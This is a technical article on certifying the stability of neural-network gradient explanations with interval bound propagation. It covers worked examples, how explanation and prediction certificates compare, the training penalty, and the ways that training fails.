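For [1, 3] × [1, 3], both ratios are 0.5 and the formula gives 1.25, which matches the lemma's radius of 5 when a radius of 4 is enough. A weight that can move by 2.5%, as in the medical tests of Wicker and colleagues, has a ratio of 0.025. At that budget, the lemma makes the radius of any one product at most about 1.024 times as large as necessary, whatever the weight multiplies.

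Rump also tested whether the excess builds up over many multiplications in a row. In most of his tests, the intervals were about as wide as those from end-point products. The worst ratio was 1.82, for a function built from products of 99 factors, and this ratio fell to 1.00 for very narrow intervals. He concluded that the excess does not build up, but 1.82 is above the limit for a single multiplication, so some build-up is possible.

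Taking the four end-point products separately for each pair of entries gives tighter limits, but it is slower because it rules out the fast matrix routines that numerical software relies on. On a parallel computer of the late 1990s, Rump multiplied two 1,000 × 1,000 interval matrices in about 16 seconds with the centre-and-radius rule, while the standard method took more than ten minutes. Wicker and colleagues add that repeated maximum and minimum operations make a bound harder to optimise during training. They suggest using the lemma in training and, if the extra precision is worth it, end-point products at test time.

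*Efficient implementation of interval matrix multiplication* offers a compromise between speed and tightness. Its method uses nine ordinary matrix products, compared with four in its account of Rump's method, and lowers the worst-case overestimation factor from 1.5 to 1.18.

### The example under a change of weights

Now keep the example's input and its bias of −0.3 fixed and let every weight vary by 10%. The first pre-activation is smallest when its weights are 0.9 and −1.1, which gives 0.54 − 0.22 − 0.3 = 0.02. Both neurons therefore stay on. The output weights lie in [1.8, 2.2] and [0.9, 1.1], and the derivatives are

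for x₁: [1.8, 2.2] × [0.9, 1.1] + [0.9, 1.1] × [0.9, 1.1] = [1.62, 2.42] + [0.81, 1.21] = [2.43, 3.63],

for x₂: [1.8, 2.2] × [−1.1, −0.9] + [0.9, 1.1] × [0.9, 1.1] = [−2.42, −1.62] + [0.81, 1.21] = [−1.61, −0.41].

So δ = (1.2, 1.2). Unlike the input change at ε = 0.1, no permitted change to the weights can reverse either sign.

These figures use end-point products. Lemma 1 gives [2.37, 3.63] and [−1.63, −0.37] instead. Each of these intervals is 1.26 wide, 1.05 times the exact width, as Rump's formula predicts for two ratios of 0.1.

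The result depends on keeping the bias fixed. If the bias can also vary by 10%, the first pre-activation can fall to 0.54 − 0.22 − 0.33 = −0.01. The neuron becomes unstable, the intervals grow to [0.81, 3.63] and [−1.61, 1.21], and the certificate no longer rules out a change of sign for the second feature. Wicker and colleagues define the relative budget γ for weights, but their forward pass also accepts bounds on the biases. A certificate against weight changes should therefore state whether the biases can vary.

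### Unstable neurons and lost correlations

When the weights are fixed and the explanation is the gradient of a class score, all the width in the gradient interval comes from unstable neurons. If there are none, every σ′ is a single number and the backward pass is an ordinary one, with δ = 0. For a network with one hidden layer, the computed width for feature i is

δᵢ = Σⱼ |wⱼ| |Wⱼᵢ|, summed over the unstable neurons j,

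where Wⱼᵢ is the weight from feature i to neuron j and wⱼ is the weight from neuron j to the score. In the example, the only unstable neuron contributes 2 × 1 to each feature.

Some of this width reflects real variation in the gradient. At ε = 0.1 the first neuron can switch off, and both computed intervals match the true ranges exactly. This example shows that limits from interval bound propagation can be exact for each feature, although Ghitu and colleagues write that they will always be loose. As with the earlier two-feature network, the box still ignores the link between the features, so it contains impossible gradients such as (3, 1).

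Lost correlations can also widen the limits on a single feature. Consider

g(x₁, x₂) = ReLU(x₁ − x₂) − ReLU(x₂ − x₁).

When one neuron is on, the other is off, and g equals x₁ − x₂. Its gradient is (1, −1) everywhere except on the line x₁ = x₂, where the ReLU's derivative is undefined. If the input interval crosses that line, both neurons are unstable. The method treats their derivatives as independent, so it also considers the impossible cases in which both are on or both are off. It bounds the partial derivative with respect to x₁ by [0, 2] and the one with respect to x₂ by [−2, 0]. Because g is linear, no attack can change its explanation, yet it gets δ = (2, 2), the same as the fragile network above.

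Depth makes this worse, because the forward pass loses correlations too. Take a layer with two neurons, each of whose weights have size 1/√2:

W = (1/√2) · [1 1; 1 −1], where the semicolon separates the two rows.

Applying W twice returns the original vector. If ten such layers follow one another, with biases that keep every ReLU on, an input perturbation of at most 0.1 changes the tenth layer's pre-activations by at most 0.1. But the method multiplies the radius by √2 at every layer, because |W| adds contributions that would partly cancel. After ten layers, the computed radius has grown 32-fold, to 3.2. If a pre-activation there has a centre of 1, its true range is [0.9, 1.1], but its computed range is [−2.2, 4.2]. The neuron never switches off, but the method counts it as unstable, which widens the gradient bounds computed in the backward pass.

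In the example where the weights change, the bounds are loose for another reason. Both derivatives contain the same output weights, but the furthest corner of the box, (3.63, −1.61), would need the second neuron's output weight to be 1.1 for one feature and 0.9 for the other, so no single choice of weights can reach it. The mean squared error at that corner is about 0.38, while the largest error under any permitted choice of weights is about 0.29. For a threshold of 0.35, the property is therefore true but the certificate fails.

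Ghitu and colleagues report that even small convolutional networks have extreme values of δ when trained without regularisation. Part of that may be slack in the bounds, which tighter relaxations and exact solvers can reduce or remove, but these methods need more computation, sometimes an exponential amount.

### Cost and permitted architectures

Wicker and colleagues say the method takes as much computation as four forward passes. Counting matrix products confirms this when the weights are fixed. An ordinary forward pass needs one product per layer. The interval forward pass needs two, one for the centre and one for the radius, and the interval backward pass needs two more. When the weights vary as well, Lemma 1 needs at least three products in each direction, which makes at least six per layer.

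Later papers use other units. Ghitu and colleagues give an upper limit of four times the computation of a standard forward and backward pass, about twice the 2022 figure. *Certified Robustness to Data Poisoning in Gradient-Based Training* (2024), which applies similar intervals to the whole of training, reports four times the computation of standard training and inference in the simplest case. By any of these measures, the method takes a small multiple of ordinary computation, regardless of the number of input features.

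A strict proof must also allow for rounding errors, because computers store only a limited number of digits. Rump's algorithms switch the processor's rounding mode and widen each radius slightly, so that the computed interval always contains the exact one. The formulas of Wicker and colleagues have no such correction. Rounding errors are normally tiny compared with the interval widths, but they could matter when a pre-activation's bound is very close to zero or a certificate barely passes its threshold.

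The method assumes that inputs and weights vary within boxes, that activation functions are monotonic, and that every other operation is affine, meaning a matrix product plus a constant. Fully connected and convolutional layers meet these conditions, but pooling and batch-normalisation layers do not because, according to Wicker and colleagues, their natural formulation does not suit a backward pass with intervals.

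That exclusion is broader than the mathematics requires. Max pooling passes on the largest of several values, so its derivative depends on which value is largest, which can change within the input interval. Average pooling is an affine operation, and so is batch normalisation after training, when it rescales each value by fixed constants. One could merge either into a neighbouring layer before computing a certificate. During training, batch normalisation uses statistics from the whole batch, so the explanation for one input depends on all the others in the batch.

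Network size is a harder limit. Wicker and colleagues ran the method on convolutional networks with more than half a million parameters, which they consider too large for exact solvers based on mixed-integer programming. They could not scale it to VGG16, a standard image classifier with 16 weight layers, because the approximation errors grow too large for the bounds to be useful.

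## How certifying an explanation differs from certifying a prediction

Wicker and colleagues took interval bound propagation from earlier work on predictions. A prediction certificate is a proof that no permitted change to the input alters the predicted class. Explanation certificates use the same arithmetic, but in general neither kind of certificate implies the other. Limits on the size of the derivatives do, however, restrict how far a prediction can move.

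### What each certificate bounds

A classifier picks the class with the highest score, so its prediction depends on the margin s_y − s_c between the score of the label y and that of each rival class c. *On Using Certified Training towards Empirical Robustness* (De Palma, Durand and colleagues, 2024) calls a network certifiably robust at an input if every margin stays at or above zero throughout the input interval. Finding the smallest margin exactly is NP-complete for ReLU networks, so in practice one computes a lower bound on each margin and checks that it is positive.

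With interval bound propagation, this takes only the forward pass. The last layer is affine, so one can subtract the rival's weights from the label's before doing any interval arithmetic. As with the loss gradient, this cancels whatever the two scores have in common. If m_c is the resulting lower limit on the margin over class c, then

log(1 + Σ exp(−m_c)), summed over the rival classes,

is a guaranteed upper limit on the cross-entropy loss in the input interval. Prediction-certified training minimises this quantity.

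An explanation certificate needs the backward pass as well as the forward pass, which doubles the number of matrix products. The certificate limits how much each derivative varies and does not directly depend on the size of the margins.

Certifying a prediction also depends on the correct label, whereas certifying an explanation does so only if the explanation is the gradient of a loss. Under De Palma and colleagues' definition, a misclassified input can't have a prediction certificate because its margin is already negative, so certified accuracy can't exceed ordinary accuracy. Wicker and colleagues describe the explanation property as "unconstrained by the ground truth". A network that gives every input the same scores has δ = 0 everywhere and passes every untargeted test, however poor its accuracy.

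A prediction certificate also needs no threshold τ, since a label either changes or stays the same. Wicker and colleagues point out that attacks on the weights, which threaten explanations, are not usually relevant to predictions.

### Two counterexamples

The network from the previous section,

f(x₁, x₂) = 2·ReLU(x₁ − x₂ − 0.3) + ReLU(x₁ + x₂),

has a score of 1.0 at the input (0.6, 0.2). Suppose it predicts the positive class whenever its score is above zero. With ε = 0.1, the limits already computed for its two neurons place the score in

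2·[0, 0.3] + [0.6, 1.0] = [0.6, 1.6].

The lower limit is well above zero, which certifies the positive prediction. But the derivative for the second feature is −1 at (0.6, 0.2) and 1 at (0.5, 0.3), so the feature counts against the positive class at the first input and in its favour at the second. If the model were assessing a loan application, the explanation of this feature's effect could reverse even though the decision was guaranteed to stay the same.

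A larger margin would not help certify the explanation. Adding a small ripple, 0.01·sin(1000x₁), to any score changes the score by at most 0.01, so it hardly affects the prediction certificate, but it changes the derivative with respect to x₁ by up to 10 in either direction. Increasing the ripple's frequency makes the change in the derivative larger without making the change in the score larger. ReLU networks can produce a similar effect with a sawtooth of many short linear pieces. Bounding the range of the output is therefore not enough to bound the gradient.

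For the opposite case, take the linear classifier

g(x₁, x₂) = x₁ − x₂ − 0.35

at the same input. Its gradient is (1, −1) everywhere, so δ = 0 for any budget and no attack can change its explanation. However, its score at (0.6, 0.2) is only 0.05. At (0.5, 0.3), which is within the budget of 0.1, the score is −0.15 and the prediction has flipped. The prediction is safe only for ε below 0.025. The explanation remains correct throughout, because the classifier uses the two features in the same way on both sides of its decision boundary.

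The later paper *Provable Gradient Editing of Deep Neural Networks* also makes this distinction. According to the paper, earlier research on editing networks with guarantees focused on the relation between inputs and outputs and did not address hard constraints on gradients.

Certifying the prediction as well as the explanation takes little extra computation, because the interval forward pass for the explanation already bounds the last hidden layer, and one more step gives the margins. Certifying the prediction also rules out the reversal of a loss gradient at the decision boundary.

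### From limits on the gradient to limits on the prediction

One connection between the two does hold. Let x′ = x + d be any point of the input interval, so that no entry of d is larger in size than ε. The straight line from x to x′ stays inside the interval, and the change in the score is the slope added up along that line:

f(x′) − f(x) = ∫₀¹ ∇f(x + td) · d dt.

Let Mᵢ be the larger of |vᵢᴸ| and |vᵢᵁ|, which is the greatest size that the derivative for feature i can have in the interval. Feature i can then contribute at most εMᵢ to the change, and adding up the features gives

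|f(x′) − f(x)| ≤ ε Σᵢ Mᵢ.

In the example network, the gradient interval is [1, 3] for the first feature and [−1, 1] for the second, so M₁ = 3 and M₂ = 1. The score can change by at most 0.1 × (3 + 1) = 0.4, so it lies in [0.6, 1.4]. The lower limit is the same 0.6 that the forward pass gave.

The upper limit is tighter than the 1.6 from the forward pass. Reaching 1.6 would require x₂ = 0.1 for the first neuron and x₂ = 0.3 for the second. The gradient interval avoids this contradiction here because it combines the two neurons' effects for each feature before the budget is applied. The score's true range is [0.7, 1.4], so the new upper limit is exact and the lower one is still slightly loose.

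The sum ΣMᵢ is an upper bound on the local Lipschitz constant, the greatest change in the output per unit of change in the input within a region. Han and Kim (2025), in *Lipschitz-Aware Linearity Grafting for Certified Robustness*, note that a small constant implies robustness only when the model is confident in its prediction. In the two-class case, this means f(x) must be larger than εΣMᵢ. With more classes, the same argument applies to each margin.

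Han and Kim also list earlier methods, including Fast-Lip and RecurJac, that bound this constant by computing limits on the derivatives layer by layer. Methods for bounding a network's derivatives over a region therefore existed before Wicker and colleagues proposed their certificate. Certifying a prediction this way requires small derivatives, but for an explanation to be stable, the derivatives must stay nearly constant, whatever their size.

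That is why a small δ alone isn't enough. Every derivative in the interval lies within δᵢ of its value vᵢ at the original input, so

Mᵢ ≤ |vᵢ| + δᵢ.

A linear classifier with weights of 1,000 has δ = 0 but a very large |vᵢ|, and a tiny change to the input can flip its prediction. Deriving a prediction certificate from δ also requires the gradient at x to be small relative to the margin.

The same steps do a little more when the explanation is the gradient of the cross-entropy loss, because that loss is never negative. Suppose first that δ = 0, so that the loss is linear over the input interval. If some step d raises the loss by a certain amount, the opposite step −d lowers it by the same amount. The loss can't fall below zero, so that amount is at most L(x), and the loss at most doubles anywhere in the interval. When δ is not zero, the loss can depart from this straight-line behaviour by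 at most εΣδᵢ in each direction, which leads to

L(x′) ≤ 2(L(x) + ε Σᵢ δᵢ).

If the right-hand side is below log 2, or about 0.69, the label has a probability above one half at every point and the prediction can't change. With δ = 0, a label probability above about 0.71 at x is enough. The guarantee still requires a good fit at the original input. If the score of the linear classifier above is the log-odds, its probability at (0.6, 0.2) is about 0.51 and its loss is 0.67, so the bound can't guarantee that its prediction stays the same.

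Gradient-certified training reduces both the loss at x and the summed width of the gradient interval, so the inequality gives a reason to expect some prediction robustness for correctly labelled training inputs.

### Whether training for one property improves the other

Wicker and colleagues tested this on the MNIST digits. They trained a fully connected and a convolutional network with their gradient penalty, then used the forward-pass bounds of Gowal and colleagues (2018) to count the test images for which no permitted change alters a correct prediction. They plot this certified accuracy as curves and describe the prediction robustness of both networks as considerable, but the text includes no percentages. The experiment supports the claim that training with the gradient penalty also produces some certified prediction robustness. The text includes no comparison with prediction-certified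 training on the same data, so the experiment doesn't support a claim about how the two methods rank.

De Palma and colleagues found a related pattern on CIFAR-10. For networks trained on attacked images, the guaranteed upper limit on the worst-case loss was lower when the training attack took more steps. They attribute this to multi-step attacks producing networks that are more nearly linear around each input, which makes the output bounds tighter. But training on stronger attacks also directly lowers the loss on attacked images, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of linearity.

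Training for certified predictions may also help certify explanations, because it narrows the intervals in the forward pass, and narrower intervals usually mean fewer unstable neurons. Han and Kim also reduce the number of unstable neurons, by replacing selected unstable ReLUs with linear functions and then fine-tuning the network on adversarial examples. They report a smaller local Lipschitz constant and better certified predictions. Because a linear function has a constant derivative, each replacement would also remove that neuron's own contribution to the width of the gradient interval.

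Wicker and colleagues measured the effect of prediction-certified training on PneumoniaMNIST. The average δ over 100 test images was 10.199 for a network with standard training and 0.026 for one with prediction-certified training, a reduction by a factor of almost 400. They report that gradient-certified training lowers δ by another two orders of magnitude. The 2022 preprint doesn't give that value, but their claim implies roughly 0.0003.

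These numbers are absolute widths, so smaller gradients alone would lower them. Part of the 10.199 may also be slack in the bounds, and any training that keeps intervals narrow reduces slack along with real variation. The reported comparison also omits the input budget and the accuracy of the prediction-certified network. The comparison is good evidence that prediction-certified training makes explanations much easier to certify in absolute terms, but weaker evidence about how much steadier the maps themselves become.

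Results from attacks are less favourable. In *Are Classification Robustness and Explanation Robustness Really Strongly Correlated?*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2024) trained networks on CIFAR-10 with TRADES, a method that penalises differences between the predictions for an original image and an attacked one. A heavier penalty makes predictions more robust. They then chose 150 images and, for each of the 22,350 ordered pairs, tried to alter the first image so that its saliency map resembled the second's. They recorded the squared distance between the two maps before and after the attack. The last column below is the fraction of the original distance that the attack removed, calculated from their averages.

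| TRADES weight | Accuracy under attack | Distance before (×10⁻⁷) | Distance after (×10⁻⁷) | Distance removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0% | 10.4 | 6.2 | 40% |
| 0.5 | 23.6% | 16.6 | 10.6 | 36% |
| 2 | 31.8% | 17.3 | 11.0 | 37% |
| 10 | 34.9% | 18.6 | 11.6 | 38% |

The distance after the attack nearly doubles from the first row to the last, but this is weak evidence that robust predictions bring robust explanations, because the distance before the attack grows almost as much. Chen and colleagues point out that the absolute reduction is larger for the more robust networks, and interpret this as a more successful attack. As a fraction of the starting distance, the reduction is about the same for all the networks. Neither measure shows that better prediction robustness made the maps much harder to manipulate.

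Chen and colleagues then trained networks with an additional term that targets only the explanation loss. They report that this made the explanations less resistant to attack but did not change the robustness of the predictions. Their tests cover only particular attacks, but the results are consistent with the counterexamples, which show that one property can change without the other.

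## Training with the gradient bound in the loss

Training for robust predictions doesn't reliably make explanations harder to manipulate. Wicker and colleagues therefore penalise the width of the gradient interval directly. Their gradient certification loss, or Grad. Cert. loss, is

L(f(x)) + α·D(x, θ, ε_t, γ_t),  with D = Σᵢ (vᵢᵁ − vᵢᴸ).

The first term is the ordinary classification loss, and θ stands for all the weights and biases. D is the sum of the computed widths over the input features, and α sets how much D contributes to the loss. The budgets ε_t and γ_t apply during training and may differ from those used in a later test.

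One training step goes as follows:

1. Run an ordinary forward pass on a batch of examples and compute the classification loss.
2. Form the input interval with budget ε_t around each input and, if γ_t is above zero, the weight intervals with relative budget γ_t.
3. Run the interval forward pass to get limits on every pre-activation.
4. Run the interval backward pass down to the input and add up the widths to get D.
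5. Average L + αD over the batch, differentiate it with respect to θ and update the network.

The last step differentiates through both interval passes. Standard software can do this because the passes consist of matrix products, absolute values, maxima and minima. The training loop doesn't search for attacks.

### What a penalty of zero implies

If D = 0, the lower and upper limits agree for every feature, because no width can be negative. The true gradient lies between these limits, so it is the same at every point of the input interval and the loss is linear there. Wicker and colleagues describe their penalty as enforcing local linearity with a guarantee. A linear function can still have D > 0, because the bounds can be loose. For example, ReLU(x₁ − x₂) − ReLU(x₂ − x₁) equals x₁ − x₂, but its computed widths can add up to D = 4.

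If the explanation is the gradient of the cross-entropy loss, a ReLU network can reach D = 0 only if the explanation map is blank. With two classes, the loss is log(1 + exp(−m)), where m is the labelled class's score minus the other's. Within each linear piece of the network, m is linear in the input, but the loss is a curved function of m. The loss can therefore be linear in the input only if m is constant, which makes the gradient zero. The same holds with more classes. The gradient of a class score, however, can be constant without being zero.

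The weight budget has a similar effect. For a linear score wᵀx, it gives D = 2γ_t Σ|wᵢ|, which is zero only if every weight is zero. In practice, training balances the classification loss against D, which ends up small but positive.

### Where the training signal comes from

For a ReLU network, part of the derivative of Wicker and colleagues' bounds is zero almost everywhere, although they describe the bounds as differentiable. The limits on a neuron's derivative σ′ depend only on the signs of its pre-activation limits, so they are step functions, and a small change in the weights usually leaves them unchanged. The derivative of D therefore contains only the effect of the weights that multiply the signal on its way back to the input, and nothing that would make an unstable neuron stable.

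The published formulas suggest that the penalty works mainly by shrinking the weights around unstable neurons. Wicker and colleagues don't analyse this question, and an implementation that smoothed the steps would behave differently.

The example network shows the effect:

f(x₁, x₂) = 2·ReLU(x₁ − x₂ − 0.3) + ReLU(x₁ + x₂).

At the input (0.6, 0.2) with ε_t = 0.1, only the first neuron is unstable. D is its output weight times the sum of the absolute values of its incoming weights, or 2 × (1 + 1) = 4. Raising its bias from −0.3 to just above −0.2 would keep the neuron on throughout the interval, so D would fall to zero and the gradient would stay at (3, −1). But the derivative of D with respect to the bias is zero, so gradient descent on the penalty never makes this change. The table shows what gradient descent does instead when the classification loss is left out and each step subtracts 0.1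 times the derivative of D.

| Step | Output weight | Incoming weights | First pre-activation | D | Gradient at the input |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | (1, −1) | [−0.10, 0.30] | 4 | (3, −1) |
| 1 | 1.80 | (0.80, −0.80) | [−0.14, 0.18] | 2.88 | (2.44, −0.44) |
| 2 | 1.64 | (0.62, −0.62) | [−0.18, 0.07] | 2.03 | (1, 1) |
| 3 | 1.52 | (0.46, −0.46) | [−0.21, −0.03] | 0 | (1, 1) |

D almost halves in two steps while the neuron is still unstable. The neuron becomes stable at the third step as a side effect, because smaller incoming weights narrow the pre-activation's interval and pull it towards the bias. The bias is negative here, so the neuron ends up off, whereas a positive bias would have left it on. The explanation no longer varies, but the second feature's derivative has gone from −1 to 1 because the network computes a different function. In real training, the classification loss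 would penalise this change if the neuron mattered for accuracy.

The training signal is richer in some settings. With softplus, the derivative changes gradually, so the penalty can also push pre-activations away from zero. If the explanation is a loss gradient, the backward pass starts from predicted probabilities, which depend smoothly on every weight and bias, so greater confidence in the predictions can lower the penalty. When γ_t is above zero, stable neurons also add to D.

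On medical images, Wicker and colleagues trained with budgets of 0.01 and still obtained certificates at 0.025. This fits the explanation that training shrinks the weights, because smaller weights narrow the gradient interval at any budget, whereas a neuron that is stable within 0.01 may not be stable within 0.025. The result doesn't rule out other causes, since training at 0.01 could also make neurons stable within 0.025.

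Weight decay, which shrinks all weights, also makes explanations more stable. *Towards Robust Explanations for Deep Neural Networks* proves that the sizes of the weight matrices limit the Hessian, and therefore how much the gradient can change. Ghitu and colleagues object that weight decay applies regardless of which features matter, so it also hampers learning from the relevant ones. When the weights are fixed and the explanation is a class score, the penalty D is more selective because it acts only on paths that pass through an unstable neuron.

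### Published settings and what they cost

These are the settings in the appendix on hyper-parameters:

| Data | Hidden layers | α | ε_t | γ_t | Epochs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult, German Credit | 2 fully connected, 256 neurons each | 1.0 | not listed | not listed | 100 |
| MNIST, fully connected | 2 fully connected, 256 neurons each | 0.5 | varied | not listed | 35 |
| MNIST, convolutional | 2 convolutional (16 and 32 filters), then 100 neurons | 0.5 | varied | not listed | 35 |
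| Medical images | as in the row above | 0.5 | 0.01 | 0.01 | not listed separately |

The main text gives the fully connected MNIST network 128 neurons per layer, not 256. Another appendix compares training methods on a network with a single hidden layer of 128. More importantly, the penalty in the main text is the sum of the widths, but according to an appendix, the loss uses their ℓ₂ norm, the square root of the sum of squared widths. For 784 pixels, the sum can be up to 28 times the ℓ₂ norm, so a value of α chosen for one version may be far too strong or too weak for the other.

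The sum also grows with the number of features, which is 2,352 for DermaMNIST and 784 for PneumoniaMNIST. If the average width is the same, α = 0.5 gives a penalty three times as large on DermaMNIST as on PneumoniaMNIST.

Raising α allows a larger loss of accuracy for the same reduction in width. Raising ε_t enlarges the region in which the gradient should stay steady, but it also makes more neurons unstable and the bounds looser. On MNIST, Wicker and colleagues report that test accuracy falls by about 2% for every 0.01 added to ε_t. Raising γ_t strengthens the penalty on almost every weight, including those around stable neurons, and any positive value slows the interval passes.

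Wicker and colleagues suggest that more tuning could recover some accuracy on their hardest dataset, images of blood cells. For prediction-certified training, *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* (2026) treats such tuning as multi-objective optimisation, a search for settings where neither accuracy nor certified robustness can improve without harming the other. The same approach would suit α, ε_t and γ_t, because no single setting is best for both.

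### How the heuristic losses differ

Wicker and colleagues compare their loss with several that don't use guaranteed bounds. In the table, T is the input interval and H is the Hessian.

| Loss | Formula | Where it checks the network |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient norm at noisy inputs | L(f(x), y) + α‖∇f(x′)‖₂², with x′ = x + random noise | at one random point |
| Gradient difference (GNORM) | L(f(x), y) + α max ‖∇f(x) − ∇f(x′)‖₁ over x′ in T | at a point found by an attack |
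| Hessian regularisation | L(f(x), y) + ζ‖H(x)‖²_F | at the training input |
| Adversarial training | max L(f(x′), y) over x′ in T | at a point found by an attack |
| Grad. Cert. | L(f(x), y) + α Σᵢ(vᵢᵁ − vᵢᴸ) | over all of T, through a bound |

If all the quantities refer to the same function, then

difference found by an attack ≤ largest true difference ≤ sum of the true widths ≤ D.

An attack can therefore underestimate how much the gradient varies, so harmful variation can go unpenalised in training. D can only overestimate it, so training may remove useful weights to prevent variation that can't occur. De Palma and colleagues describe the same problem in training for predictions, where loose interval bounds noticeably reduce ordinary accuracy. However, they also report that interval bounds work better for training than tighter bounds, which make the loss harder to optimise, so tightening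 the bounds won't necessarily help.

**Gradient norm at noisy inputs.** Wicker and colleagues trace this loss to a 1992 proposal by Drucker and LeCun. Their main text describes it as minimising a difference between gradients, but the formula in their appendix penalises the gradient's size. A linear score with large weights therefore incurs a large penalty even though its gradient is constant. A single random point can also easily miss a change in the gradient. In the example network, the first neuron switches off in one eighth of the input interval, so a uniformly random point misses the change seven times out of eight.

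The **gradient difference** loss directly penalizes variation in the gradient. Wicker and colleagues search for the worst point with ten steps of projected gradient descent, which repeatedly moves the input to increase the difference and returns it to the interval if it leaves. Like the explanation attacks, the search needs second derivatives, so they replace ReLU with softplus.

This loss adapts one from *Robust Attribution Regularization* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2019), whose penalty is λ max ‖IG(x, x′)‖₁. IG is the integrated gradient of the loss between x and x′, which divides the change in the loss among the features. The two penalties differ even for a linear function wᵀx. Its gradient never changes, so the adapted penalty is zero, but the original penalty is εΣ|wᵢ| because the function's value still changes. The original therefore limits changes in both the loss and the explanation.

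Chen, Wu and colleagues show that other losses in the table are special cases of their framework. Replacing the 1-norm with a plain sum turns it into adversarial training, since the features' contributions add up to the whole change in the loss. Approximating the integral by its first term gives a penalty on the gradient's size. They also propose a combined loss, max {L(f(x′), y) + β‖IG(x, x′)‖₁}. Wicker and colleagues print it with L(f(x), y) in place of L(f(x′), y). Since x doesn't change during the search, that formula is the gradient-difference loss with α = 1. This is probably a misprint, because they describe the combined loss as including robust optimisation.

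The attack-based penalty is also hard to minimise. Chen, Wu and colleagues found that when training on MNIST stopped, the classification loss was typically about 1, while the explanation penalty was still between 10 and 20. They also found that deeper networks trained less stably, and they link this to the use of second derivatives.

**Hessian regularisation** penalises the sum of squared second derivatives at the training input x. Computing this sum exactly would take one backward pass per pixel. *Towards Robust Explanations for Deep Neural Networks* estimates it by drawing a random vector u with independent entries of mean 0 and variance 1 and computing ‖Hu‖², where H is the Hessian. The average of ‖Hu‖² over u equals the required sum. This method also needs softplus. A small Hessian at x doesn't limit the Hessian elsewhere in the interval, so the penalty may miss a sharp bend nearby. On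 CIFAR-10, strong regularisation reduced accuracy. Wicker and colleagues used a weight of only 0.1 on their financial data because larger values reduced performance significantly.

The adversarial training loss limits the change in the prediction but has no term for the explanation. It also underestimates the worst-case loss whenever the attack misses the worst point. *Use Perturbations when Learning from Explanations* (2023) notes that, in a related setting, attack-based training can require a lot of computation and interval-based training scales poorly to large networks.

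None of these penalties deals directly with the order of the features. Chen, Guo and colleagues (2022) show in *Provable Robust Saliency-based Explanations* that reducing the Hessian alone is not enough to keep a ranking stable, because the ranking also depends on the gap between the features' scores. The same applies to D. Derivatives of 0.50 and 0.49 can swap places when each interval is only 0.02 wide, while derivatives of 0.9 and 0.1 keep their order even if each can move by 0.25 in either direction. Chen, Guo and colleagues therefore add a term that widens the gaps between the top features and the rest.

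### Failures to watch for

Since D depends on the scale of the scores, training can reduce it just by making them smaller, which shrinks the gradient without making it steadier. Halving both output weights in the example network halves D from 4 to 2 and the gradient from (3, −1) to (1.5, −0.5), but an attack can still change the map's direction just as much. Tracking D divided by Σ|vᵢ| alongside D can reveal this. The ratio is 1 both before and after the halving. If D falls while the ratio stays level, the training has mainly changed the scale.

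**The loss gradient saturates.** If the example score is the log-odds of the correct class, adding 5 to it raises the label's probability at the input from 0.73 to 0.998 and shrinks the loss gradient more than a hundredfold, but leaves the score's gradient unchanged. A loss gradient that collapses when the score gradient does not is therefore a sign of saturation. Computing D for the score as well shows how much of the apparent improvement comes from confidence.

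**Too many neurons switch off.** In *Fast Certified Robust Training with Short Warmup*, Shi, Wang and colleagues (2021) observed this problem in prediction-certified training. Neurons that are off for every allowed input have the tightest bounds, so training favours them, and the network loses capacity. The example network shows how the gradient penalty could have the same effect. A growing share of neurons with an upper pre-activation limit at or below zero is a sign of the problem. Shi and colleagues reduced it with batch normalisation and a penalty on unbalanced neuron states. The neuron-state penalty is easier to adopt because Wicker and colleagues' framework doesn't cover batch normalisation.

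**The network can collapse towards a linear model.** With extreme settings on half-moons, a two-dimensional toy dataset, Wicker and colleagues obtained a classifier that was linear everywhere. One way this can happen is through overlapping input intervals. If the gradient is constant on each of two overlapping intervals, it must have the same value on both, so a chain of such intervals spreads one gradient across the data. At ε_t = 0.01, the intervals around two images overlap only if no pixel differs by more than 0.02, so the risk is greater for densely packed, low-dimensional data. Signs of collapse are nearly identical score gradients for very different inputs and training accuracy close to that of logistic regression.

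**The bound becomes vacuous.** If ε_t is large enough, every neuron is unstable. For a class score with fixed weights, D is then the product of the absolute weights along each path from an input feature to the score, summed over all paths. In the example network, this happens once ε_t exceeds 0.4, and D stays at 6 however large ε_t gets. The penalty then acts as a general weight penalty and no longer depends on the training example. The signs of this are that nearly 100% of neurons are unstable and D is nearly the same for all inputs. The network may still resist attacks, but few certificates will hold.

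Large bounds are most likely at the start of training. Shi and colleagues calculate that, with the common Xavier initialisation, a layer multiplies the average interval width by about ¼√n, where n is the number of inputs to each neuron. This factor is 4 for 256 inputs and about 45 for 32,768. They instead draw the initial weights with a standard deviation of √(2π)/n, which keeps the average width roughly constant from layer to layer.

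The other common remedy in prediction-certified training is a warm-up, which starts with the ordinary loss and then gradually raises the input budget from zero. One earlier method used a 900-epoch warm-up on CIFAR-10. De Palma and colleagues add that prediction-certified training usually relies on fairly shallow networks and on gradient clipping, which caps the size of each update. Wicker and colleagues list neither a warm-up nor a special initialisation among their settings. Their networks have at most three hidden layers, so the intervals have few layers over which to widen, and the same settings may fail on a deeper network.

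## Testing the trained network: attacks, certificates and lost accuracy

Penalising the gradient interval can lower a network's accuracy, and it can shrink the gradient without making it steadier. No single number measures both problems, so a test of the trained network should measure its accuracy, robustness to attacks and certified robustness. Wicker and colleagues reported all three for networks trained on six datasets.

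### Three figures side by side

For a targeted attack, both robustness figures count the test inputs whose map stays further than τ from the target map:

attack robustness = share of inputs with h(v^targ, v^adv) > τ,

certified robustness = share of inputs with h(v^targ, v^cert) > τ.

Here v^adv is the map that the attack produced, and v^cert is the point in the computed box that is closest to the target. Suppose an attack fails on 90 of 100 test inputs and the certificate holds for 60. Then 60 inputs are safe, 10 are unsafe and 30 are undecided, so the true robustness lies between 60% and 90%. These bounds hold only if the attack and the certificate use the same inputs, target, budget, threshold and explained function.

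An undecided input may be safe or unsafe. For example, the network 2·ReLU(x₁ − x₂ − 0.3) + ReLU(x₁ + x₂) has a constant gradient close to (0.6, 0.2), so an attack that follows derivatives has no direction to move in and fails. With ε = 0.1, the certificate also fails, because the first neuron is unstable. An attacker who knows this can lower that neuron's pre-activation by moving to (0.5, 0.3), which changes the map, so the input is unsafe. Both tests can also fail for ReLU(x₁ − x₂) − ReLU(x₂ − x₁), but no attack exists there because the function is linear.

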